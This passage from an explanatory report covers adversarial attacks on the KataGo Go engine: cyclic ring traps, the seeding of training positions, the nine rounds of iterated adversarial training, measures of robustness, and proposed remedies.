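The mixed network was also limited in how well it judged the rings. Ju and colleagues trained both networks to predict the final owner of each point on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the squared error on the cyclic positions. The average error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If this is an average per point, a network that always predicted 0, favoring neither player, would score exactly 1. On that reading, the mixed network had mostly stopped making confident errors but still did not judge the rings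 well.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues name self-play as "a likely remaining candidate" because convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation. An engine that only plays an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never explore the moves that would expose its mistakes.

If both sides in a self-play game wrongly evaluate Black's ring as safe, White has no reason to spend moves surrounding it. The ring usually survives, and the value head trains on another game in which such a ring did no harm. The mistake is corrected only if White happens to capture the ring anyway. If Wu's limit of one game in a thousand holds for self-play, at most about 57,000 of the 2022 network's 56.6 million training games contained a large vulnerable ring, and the ring would have been captured in only a fraction of those.

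Researchers already knew that ordinary self-play can fail in non-transitive games. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training is not one of these. One reader in the forum discussion pointed out that the two explanations are compatible, since the network's design may make the right rule hard to learn while self-play provides too little training pressure to learn it.

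The transformer engine's loss to Ryan Li, the 4-dan professional, gives some support to the part of the explanation about rare positions. Li won that game with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. KataGo once had trouble with this opening, until Wu added positions from it to the starting positions for self-play. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from special positions. Tseng and colleagues did not have KataGo's collection of these positions, and their engine had the same trouble. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the engine won. Wu also reported that KataGo's predictions for many cyclic positions changed dramatically within two months of adding such positions to its self-play.

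The results of Ju and colleagues give some reason to doubt that self-play alone is to blame. Their 19-by-19 networks learned from a million games between strong human players and never played against themselves, yet the convolutional one lost 70.4% of its games from the cyclic positions. Large rings are rare in human games as well, so a shortage of examples could explain both this result and KataGo's mistakes. The evidence against self-play as the cause is weak, though, because these networks played far worse than the 2022 KataGo network and may have lost some of the games through ordinary bad play.

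Tseng and colleagues also mention a broader possibility, that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. The transformer experiment cannot exclude this, because its engine learned by self-play, as KataGo did. A more direct test would train the same network with and without self-play, bring both versions to a similar strength, and then train a new adversary against each.

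## How did the attack change as new KataGo networks were released?

Starting in December 2022, David Wu had KataGo begin a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Within five months, networks trained on these games almost never lost to the original adversary. But whenever the researchers trained an adversary further against a newer network, it started winning again, usually by capturing a ring of a different size or in a different part of the board.

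The table gives the main win rates in order of the network's date. All the adversaries used 600 visits a move. The May 2023 adversary is the original one after further training, and the researchers call three later adversaries "gift", "continuous" and "big". A dash means the researchers reported the win rate but not the number of games.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Games |
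|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, the last before seeding | original | 200 | 100% | 50 |
| May 2023 | original | 1 (no search) | 5.9% | 2,000 |
| May 2023 | original | 1,600 | 0% | 400 |
| May 2023 | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 400 |
| May 2023 | May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 40 |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | – |
| December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| December 2023 | continuous | 65,536 | 27% | – |
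| December 2023 | big | 65,536 | 35% | – |
| May 2024 | gift | 512 | 0% | 200 |
| May 2024 | continuous | 4,096 | 3% | – |
| May 2024 | big | 4,096 | 75% | – |
| May 2024 | big | 65,536 | 56% | – |

### The seeded positions

Wu chose the positions by hand from the original adversary's training and test games. According to a chat message of 15 December 2022 that Wang and colleagues quote, he also spent several hours adding contrasting examples. These show the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real.

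An eye is false if the opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may be connected to the rest of the group around the other side of the ring, which makes the eye real. A network trained only on doomed rings might wrongly learn to treat every ring as lost. The contrasting examples encourage it to judge rings by their liberties and eyes instead.

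Games that start from seeded positions continue as ordinary self-play, so seeding only changes how often the network meets rings in danger. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games, or one in 1,250, started from these positions. Wu wrote that he would see over the following weeks whether "that tiny rate has any effect". The training run gathered about 266 million rows of data between the last network before seeding and the May 2023 network. If each game produced as many rows as earlier games had, that is roughly 5.2 million games, and about 4,000 of them would have started from cyclic positions at the initial rate.

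Go players online later found other arrangements of rings that fooled KataGo, and Wu added some of these too. Tseng and colleagues report that seeded games grew to a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. That was still a small part of the roughly 14% that start from special positions.

The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks all improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data. All networks in the training run learn from the same games, so this suggests that the seeded games mattered more than network size.

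### The May 2023 network

By May 2023, the newest 60-block network had trained on cyclic positions for five months. The original adversary had won all 50 games against the December 2022 60-block network, which used 200 visits. Against the new network, it won 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 at 1,600 visits, so its true win rate at 1,600 visits is almost certainly below 1%. In a smaller test, the new network won all 50 games with only 32 visits.

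Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps, which took 1,155 V100 GPU-days. They first used an earlier 60-block network as the victim and raised its visits from 32 to 1,600. Then they switched to the May 2023 network, started again at 32 visits and worked up to 2,048. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each level before moving to the next.

This restored much of the attack's strength. The adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits, where the victim used ten search threads. With only 40 games, the 95% interval for the second result runs from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but according to the researchers' web page *Early adversarial training*, the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

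After the extra training, the adversary did worse against other networks. It won 212 of 380 games (56%) against the 2022 network, down from 97.3%. Against a contemporary 18-block network, which had also trained on cyclic positions, it won 51 of 400 games at 4,096 visits (12.75%). So the adversary had specialised in the network it was training against, and KataGo's networks did not all share one mistake that a single trap could exploit equally well.

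Wang and colleagues stopped the run because of a conference deadline, while the win rate at 4,096 visits was still rising by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of computation. Extending this trend by eye, they estimated that the adversary might win more than 90% of games after about 10,000 GPU-days. That is a little over three doublings from 1,155 GPU-days, so the estimate assumes a gain of about 14 points per doubling.

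This is a weak basis for a forecast. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so the line has to flatten eventually, and it may do so well before 90%. Two software crashes also disrupted the run, and after one of them the win rate fell sharply and then recovered. Nobody has reported continuing the run to check the forecast.

If the forecast of 10,000 GPU-days were right, fooling the May 2023 network would take far more compute than fooling the 2022 one. Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training up to May 2023 had taken 25,888 GPU-days, so the attack would need 39% as much. The original adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 network using about 10% of the compute that had trained that network. Wang and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

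### The December 2023 network

KataGo's strongest network at the end of 2023 had 18 blocks. Since seeding began, it had received 3.3 times as much training, measured in data rows, as the May 2023 network.

To attack KataGo, Tseng and colleagues trained a "continuous adversary" against a series of its networks. They began with a network released in August 2023, playing without search, and switched to a newer one 16 times as KataGo's own training went on. Training started from the May 2023 adversary and took another 1,098 GPU-days.

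The victim had reached 1,024 visits in the training curriculum when the researchers found that some earlier increases had been premature, because unrepresentative samples of games had made the adversary look stronger than it was. They went back to 256 visits. The last victim in training was a network released on 11 December 2023, playing with 512 visits. The final tests used a slightly newer December 2023 network, which the adversary had never trained against.

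It won 65% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its rings were much more alike than the original adversary's. When the researchers overlaid the captured rings from many games, the adversary's inside group had nearly the same shape every time. They suspect that KataGo's training on cyclic positions had closed off many of the easier traps, leaving the adversary fewer to choose from.

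*Positional adversarial training* describes an adversary's win over KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary, playing Black, claimed a sizable area in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo had loosely surrounded it. At move 122 the adversary completed its usual inside shape, in which Black and White stones cut each other apart in two places. KataGo then closed its ring while the adversary surrounded the ring. KataGo could have escaped at move 210, for example by connecting its stones at the point where Black played next, but it played elsewhere. Black captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

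The researchers trained another adversary against a network they had hardened themselves, and never against any of KataGo's seeded networks. It still won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Since this adversary also captures rings, its success is further evidence that the December 2023 network had not learned a general rule for judging them.

Tseng and colleagues also found the gift attack, which does not need a ring. It won 91% of games against this network at 512 visits but weakened quickly beyond about 1,000. KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones, and KataGo cannot capture one in return because that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the extra move to give a dead group its second eye, which can decide the game.

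### The May 2024 network

In February 2024, after the researchers told him about both attacks, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries' games to KataGo's training. This worked faster than the first round of seeding. By May 2024 the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions that the gift adversary set up. Yet the adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. The adversary had apparently learned to lead one particular network into these positions, while the older networks played differently on the way there.

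The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network, again starting from the May 2023 adversary. They began with the victim at 16 visits and repeatedly doubled that number up to 1,024. The new adversary is called the big adversary because its rings are larger than the original adversary's and oblong. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Neither of the other two cyclic adversaries trained against seeded networks won as often at a comparable number of visits.

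It also took much less training than the others, only 293 GPU-days on top of the May 2023 adversary. The researchers stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because each game against a victim with many visits had come to take a lot of compute to generate.

This result counts against the 2023 forecast. The big adversary had trained against seeded networks for 1,448 GPU-days, including the 1,155 that produced the May 2023 adversary. On the earlier trend line, that much computation would have given a win rate of about 52% against the May 2023 network. It instead won 75% against a network that had trained for 4.7 times as long since seeding began. More adversarial training of KataGo did not steadily increase the computation needed to beat it.

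The two attacks also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the seeded games. The victims had different designs, with 60 blocks in May 2023 and 18 in May 2024. The researchers had also improved their training settings. Earlier adversaries had often done better in training than in test games because their victims played slightly differently in the two. In test games, KataGo chooses moves by a cautious estimate of their value that favours moves it has searched thoroughly, but this rule had been switched off in training. The researchers trained the big adversary against a victim with the same settings as in test games.

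Tseng and colleagues also matched the big adversary against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. The big adversary won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the continuous adversary won 27%, even though the continuous adversary had trained against networks released shortly before this one and had used almost four times as much extra computation. They guess that the continuous adversary's long curriculum slowed it down and that it had settled early on a narrow kind of trap that was hard to improve. They do not think that the December 2023 network was harder to exploit than its successor.

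In a game from *Positional adversarial training*, the big adversary set up its attack slowly. Playing Black against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, it started with a loose framework open towards the centre and completed its inside group by move 63. For more than fifty moves it then alternated between the right side of the board and stray moves near the future ring, and it began surrounding the ring in earnest around move 129.

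Some of Black's later moves, such as move 179, connected the stones surrounding KataGo's ring and gave them more liberties, so KataGo would have had to start capturing them earlier to save the ring. KataGo's losing mistake was move 198, which closed the ring. Black captured the ring 35 moves later and won by 120.5 points.

### What the attacks and the seeding cost

Training the continuous adversary took 4,476 GPU-days, or 13% of the estimated compute used to train the network it attacked. The big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the estimate for its victim. Both totals include training the adversaries they started from. The gift adversary took about 6% of its victim's training compute. It started from an early version of the original adversary and needed about 1,700 more GPU-days.

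These percentages compare the attacks with KataGo's entire training, almost all of which went into playing ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took 18,412 GPU-days between the last network before seeding and the May 2024 network. If the seeded games, which trained KataGo on rings, took a few tenths of a percent of that, they probably used fewer than 100 GPU-days, plus Wu's time for choosing positions.

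The four adversaries took about 4,240 GPU-days of additional training in total, so by this rough count seeding took far less compute than attacking. But seeding protected KataGo mainly against adversaries whose games Wu had already seen. A later attacker could start from an older adversary, as the researchers did each time, and needed only to find a ring that the seeded positions did not cover well.

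### Did more search help the newer networks?

All the adversaries in the table did worse against victims that searched more. With win rates converted to Elo points, the December 2023 network gained about 280 points against the continuous adversary between 4,096 and 65,536 visits (four doublings), or 70 per doubling. Over the same range, the May 2024 network gained about 149 points against the big adversary, or 37 per doubling. The May 2023 network gained about 54 points per doubling up to 100,000 visits, although this figure depends on its 40 games at the higher setting.

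The 2022 network had gained about 41 points per doubling against the original adversary. So seeding did not reliably make search a better defence, and extra search helped about as much against the big adversary's traps as it had against the original ones. These figures don't account for uncertainty in the win rates, which is hard to estimate for the two later networks without knowing the number of games.

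Tseng and colleagues also measured how quickly extra visits raised each network's win rate against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The same extra visits helped less against the strongest adversaries. The gift attack was an exception, and the December 2023 network could largely overcome it by searching more. They think this is because the gift attack's decisive sequence is short and always about the same length, whereas a ring can become impossible to save many moves before it is captured.

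### Where does the 92% figure come from?

Tseng and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning the original adversary raised its win rate against a KataGo network trained on cyclic positions from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The 92% figure does not appear in their table of results, and they don't specify the network or visit count in that passage, either in the long version or in the one published at the AAAI conference in 2025.

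The 8% compute figure in the introduction seems to refer to the big adversary and the May 2024 network. Training the big adversary took 8.8% as much compute as training that network, while the continuous adversary took 13% as much as the December 2023 network. If so, the victim must have used fewer than 4,096 visits, because the big adversary won only 75% of games at that setting.

The 92% figure may instead refer to the continuous adversary. An appendix of the long version reports that this adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, also without giving a visit count. No other published result for a cyclic adversary against KataGo's own seeded networks is as close to 92%, but the cost does not match. In either case, the victim probably used a few hundred visits. The researchers estimate that this is enough for superhuman play, but the 75% and 56% win rates against the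 May 2024 network are better evidence of how well the attack works against a victim that searches deeply.

### Networks since May 2024

The network that the big adversary beat was the strongest of its size, but KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks with 28 blocks in the same month. Tseng and colleagues did not test these. To do so, they would have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into the modified copy that runs their attack.

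The researchers' published win rates therefore stop at May 2024 and don't cover the 28-block networks or the transformer networks that KataGo's training run adopted in August 2026.

If Wu has seeded later games with the big adversary's rings, that adversary would probably lose nearly all its games in a new test, as the original and continuous adversaries did after their positions entered the training data. But a low win rate for an old adversary would be little evidence of how KataGo would do against a newly trained one. Each KataGo network that the researchers attacked with a newly trained adversary, in May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, lost a substantial share of its games.

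A larger network or a transformer might resist the attack better, though the earlier experiments give little reason to expect this. The researchers' own transformer engine lost 78% of its games to a fine-tuned cyclic adversary. That result may not carry over to KataGo's transformers, because the engine trained without seeded cyclic positions and with about 1.4% of the computation used for the May 2024 network. A fair test would be to fine-tune the big adversary against one of the newer networks and measure its win rate at 4,096 and 65,536 visits, the settings used for the May 2024 network.

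## Did stronger adversarial training stop the attack?

Stronger adversarial training made the attack harder but did not stop it. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network for nine rounds against cyclic adversaries, using a far larger share of such games than KataGo's own seeded training does. They then trained one more adversary, which won 42% of its games against the resulting network at 65,536 visits.

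### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The experiment started from the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary against it. The final victim is the one from the ninth round (v9 in the paper, dated January 2024), and the final adversary (a9) is the one they then trained against it.

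The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. The other 82% were self-play games, which preserved its ordinary strength. About 90% of the training data came from self-play, because those games supplied both sides' moves, while games against the adversary supplied only the victim's. The researchers chose this proportion after trying ten different ones. With 80% self-play data or less, the network often did much worse against a copy of the 2022 network. With 95% or more, it took longer to learn to beat the adversary.

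In KataGo's seeded training, the network plays both sides from positions that a person has picked. Here the victim trained by playing against the adversary instead. This method needs no Go expert, but it uses games less efficiently, because the players have to reach a position with a ring before the victim can learn anything about rings. The researchers were also more willing than KataGo's developer to give up some strength in ordinary games.

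The researchers stopped training a victim when its win rate levelled off, then chose a version by hand, preferring versions from stable stretches of training. They had no consistent rule for the adversaries, but usually stopped training one when it won most of its games at a chosen number of victim visits or had used up its computing budget.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against | The new adversary's trap |
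|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | ring with an eye, small living group inside |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | larger ring, very large inside group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | small inside group on the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | as in round 4, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | little change |
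| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | inside group with kos, most often two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | inside group with kos, most often one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | diamond of four stones inside |

Attacking took 5,114 GPU-days in total and defending took 282, about an eighteenth as much. The attack total includes 420 GPU-days that the researchers spent in round 4 training the adversary against a half-finished version of the victim, a step they later suspected they could have skipped.

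The compute needed for attacks may also have limited what the victims learned. From round 5 to round 8, the adversaries never advanced past victims using 64 visits, and Tseng and colleagues were unsure whether defending against such weak attackers taught the victims much.

### Win rates against the final victim

Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when the victim used 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terrible Go. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its pool of recent training games was large enough to include games from all of them.

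With very few visits, the victims stayed vulnerable. In round 9, the victim won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits, but with 8 visits its win rate rose only from 49% to 74%. The 97% win rate therefore depended partly on search, and not only on what the network had learned about rings.

The next table shows how the final victim did against four opponents. The researchers don't say how many games these results are based on. The last column counts everything that went into each opponent, including the earlier adversaries it started from.

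| Opponent | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training, as a share of the final victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 network, also with 4,096 visits | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

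The shares depend on which training is counted. The final victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the training of all nine adversaries it trained against, including the original. Without them, its own training comes to about 21,960 GPU-days, and the final adversary's share rises from 26% to 33%. An attacker who already had the adversary from round 8 would have needed only the 1,005 GPU-days of the last round.

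The final adversary also beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, which had held up well against their own adversaries. Those victims were probably no safer than the final one. The researchers think the adversaries trained against them had got stuck refining a weak attack.

The defence made the network weaker in ordinary play (last row of the table). Tseng and colleagues rate the final victim at 5,017 with 4,096 visits, which is 107 points below the 2022 network but still more than 1,000 points above the best human.

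### Two attackers from other starting points

The final adversary descended from the adversaries that the victim had learned to beat. To test attackers without that history, the researchers trained two more directly against the final victim, without access to the intermediate versions.

The atari adversary, named for the many stones it leaves open to immediate capture, was trained from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet build rings. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it won more than 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended 2022 network.

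Its trap uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them:

```
O . O
O . O
```

The joint is normally a strong connection, because if Black plays on one of the two empty points, White can play on the other. But both points are also liberties of the white group, and this exchange fills them.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which the victim, playing White with 512 visits, formed such joints at moves 24, 28 and 52. By move 102 the joints were part of a large ring, which the adversary, playing Black, spent more than a hundred moves surrounding. At move 217 Black began threatening to split the joints. White connected at moves 218 and 220, losing liberties each time, and made the fatal mistake at move 222. Black captured the whole ring on the next move.

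White could have saved itself by capturing one of the many black stones in atari. The adversary probably leaves such stones around because it started from an early version that already surrounded large groups with loose stones and kos.

The stall adversary started from the fully trained original adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days. It passes for its first few moves. In the game on the website, it placed its first stone at move 9, then built an inside group much like the original adversary's. Nobody knows whether the passing helps. Passing may give the victim's network a position with an unusual number of stones for that stage of the game, or it may just suit how this adversary plays on the rest of the board.

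Both attackers stopped improving and nearly always lost to the victim at 4,096 visits, which is the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. Tseng and colleagues still do not rule out that outsiders could beat the final victim at high visits, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The network an adversary starts from also seems to matter. When the researchers started one from a copy of the 2022 network, its win rate in training against that same network stayed flat for 50 million steps. An attacker's failure may therefore be due as much to its starting point as to the victim.

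### What did the victims learn about rings?

A strong human player would hardly notice the changes in the attack from round to round. The defence is usually to capture the inside group in time, whether the ring is near a corner or in the centre, and whether it surrounds a diamond or a group with two kos. Tseng and colleagues judge that a player who knows how to beat one of these traps almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

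The victims did not transfer what they had learned to new versions of the attack. In round 9, the victim learned to beat the round 8 adversary about 97% of the time, but the next adversary beat it by building a slightly smaller ring around a different inside group. If the victim had learned a general rule, such as how to count a ring's liberties correctly, changing the inside group should not have mattered much. Instead, it seems to have learned to recognize particular losing rings, or particular ways of being led into them.

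The victims also showed signs of some general learning. The adversary that the researchers had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network took no part in the nine rounds, yet the victims got better at beating it until round 4, then stopped improving. That adversary won only 5% of its games against the final victim.

The experiment is also a limited test of whether a network could learn the general rule. The victims trained for 256 million steps in all, mostly on ordinary self-play, and all the adversaries they faced descended from one program. The possible traps are far more varied, because rings differ in size, in the number of liberties each group has, and in whether they contain an eye or involve a ko, and these features combine. KataGo handles ordinary capturing races well even though they vary just as much, but those come up constantly in self-play.

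### Three ways to measure robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, and the final victim does not do equally well on all of them.

A program lacks *human robustness* if a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its moves and reliably turn a loss into a win. The definition covers only opponents that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of computation and gray-box access. The final victim clearly lacks human robustness, since an amateur would escape these traps almost every time.

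*Training-compute robustness* measures how much it costs to train an attacker:

```
R(p) = the smallest training cost of any adversary that
       wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against the victim,
       using no more computation per move than the victim does
```

With p = 0.5, this is the compute needed to win half the games. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because an attack that needs less compute may always exist, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit. The compute used to train the victim is also an upper limit, since a second network like it would win half the games.

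At 4,096 visits, the final adversary puts the upper limit on the compute needed for a successful attack on the final victim at 7,337 GPU-days. Against the patched 2022 network at the same setting, a half-trained version of the original adversary had won 64.6% of games after only 750 GPU-days. The nine rounds of adversarial training therefore raised the known compute for an attack about tenfold. At 512 visits, however, the atari adversary lowers the limit for the final victim to 1,401 GPU-days. At 65,536 visits, none of these attackers has won half of its games.

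*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's results improve when it gets more computation during play. A victim lacks it if its results improve more slowly against an adversary than against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

Between 512 and 4,096 visits, the final victim gained about 270 Elo points per doubling of its visits against the atari adversary and about 300 against the stall adversary. Against the final adversary, it gained only about 30 per doubling between 4,096 and 65,536 visits. The undefended 2022 network had gained about 41 per doubling against the original adversary. So the final victim can overcome the atari and stall adversaries by searching more, but extra search helps it no more against the final adversary than it helped the undefended network against the original one.

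### Proposed remedies

The researchers' first proposal is to train against many more attacks, because each defence took little computation. At the average for the nine rounds, a hundred rounds would take about 3,100 GPU-days for the victims and 57,000 for the adversaries, more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network. Reducing the computation needed for attacks would therefore help more than reducing it for defences.

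One candidate defence is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for real games that cause mistakes. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may help a network generalise from the attacks it has seen. However, the disturbances may not resemble anything that happens on a Go board.

Doing without a trained attacker also saves computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations that a program handles badly, and contrasts its speed with the heavy computation needed for the attack on KataGo. The paper does not test MADRID on Go. The method would suit seeded training, which needs misjudged positions but not an opponent able to reach them.

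A second remedy is to train against more varied opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few kinds of adversary. They trained victims against populations of opponents in two simple environments. New attackers then needed more training to exploit these victims, and larger populations gave more protection. This fits the Go experiment, where all the adversaries came from one family. However, both environments were far simpler than Go, and the defence did not rule out a successful attack.

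Other training algorithms build this variety in. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a population of strategies and repeatedly add a new one, trained to do well against a weighted mixture of the existing ones. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) says only that this can "potentially" make the resulting strategy more robust than self-play does. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, aims at a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit in a two-player game like Go. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so size alone does not rule the method out. But DeepNash only approximates the equilibrium, so opponents may still be able to exploit it.

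Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack. The nine rounds give this some support, since every defence took much less computation than the attack that followed it. But an attacker who needs only one win could still get it before the victim adapts.

These were still proposals when Tseng and colleagues published the conference version of their paper in April 2025, and no one has since published a test of them on Go. KataGo's developers have meanwhile worked on playing strength. They added a network trained with a new optimiser in March 2026 and a larger one in April. In September they reported that training problems were probably holding back their new transformers.
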